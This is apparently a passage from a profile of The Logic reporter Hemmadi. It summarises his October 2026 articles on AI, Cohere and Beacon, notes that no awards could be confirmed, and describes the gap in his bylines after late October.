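Seven of his ten newest articles, published between 5 and 28 October 2026, were on the AI beat, a similar share to the earlier sample. Six of the ten were longer pieces. One explained why inventing a new material with AI is easier than manufacturing it. Another covered Cohere's release of North 2, software that lets non-technical staff use AI agents and gives companies more control over costs. He also wrote a feature on Beacon, the subject of his November 2025 briefing. When the feature ran, Beacon was buying companies that make software for campgrounds and soccer leagues, and adding staff and tools to increase their profits.

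His staff biography lists no awards, and no organizer's page has been found that confirms an award, nomination, panel or broadcast appearance.

Hemmadi's latest known solo article is the feature on Beacon, published on 19 October. His latest shared byline is on a 28 October report, written with six colleagues, about what businesses wanted from the federal budget. On 1 December, his author page at The Logic showed nothing newer. That was a long gap, as he had been publishing about once every working day. Colleagues covered parts of his beat in November. Catherine McIntyre reported on a parliamentary committee's interest in Cohere, and David Reevely wrote a feature on quantum startups. Hemmadi's author page still listed him as a reporter and described the AI beat in the present tense, so he most likely still held the job, but the reason for the gap is unknown.
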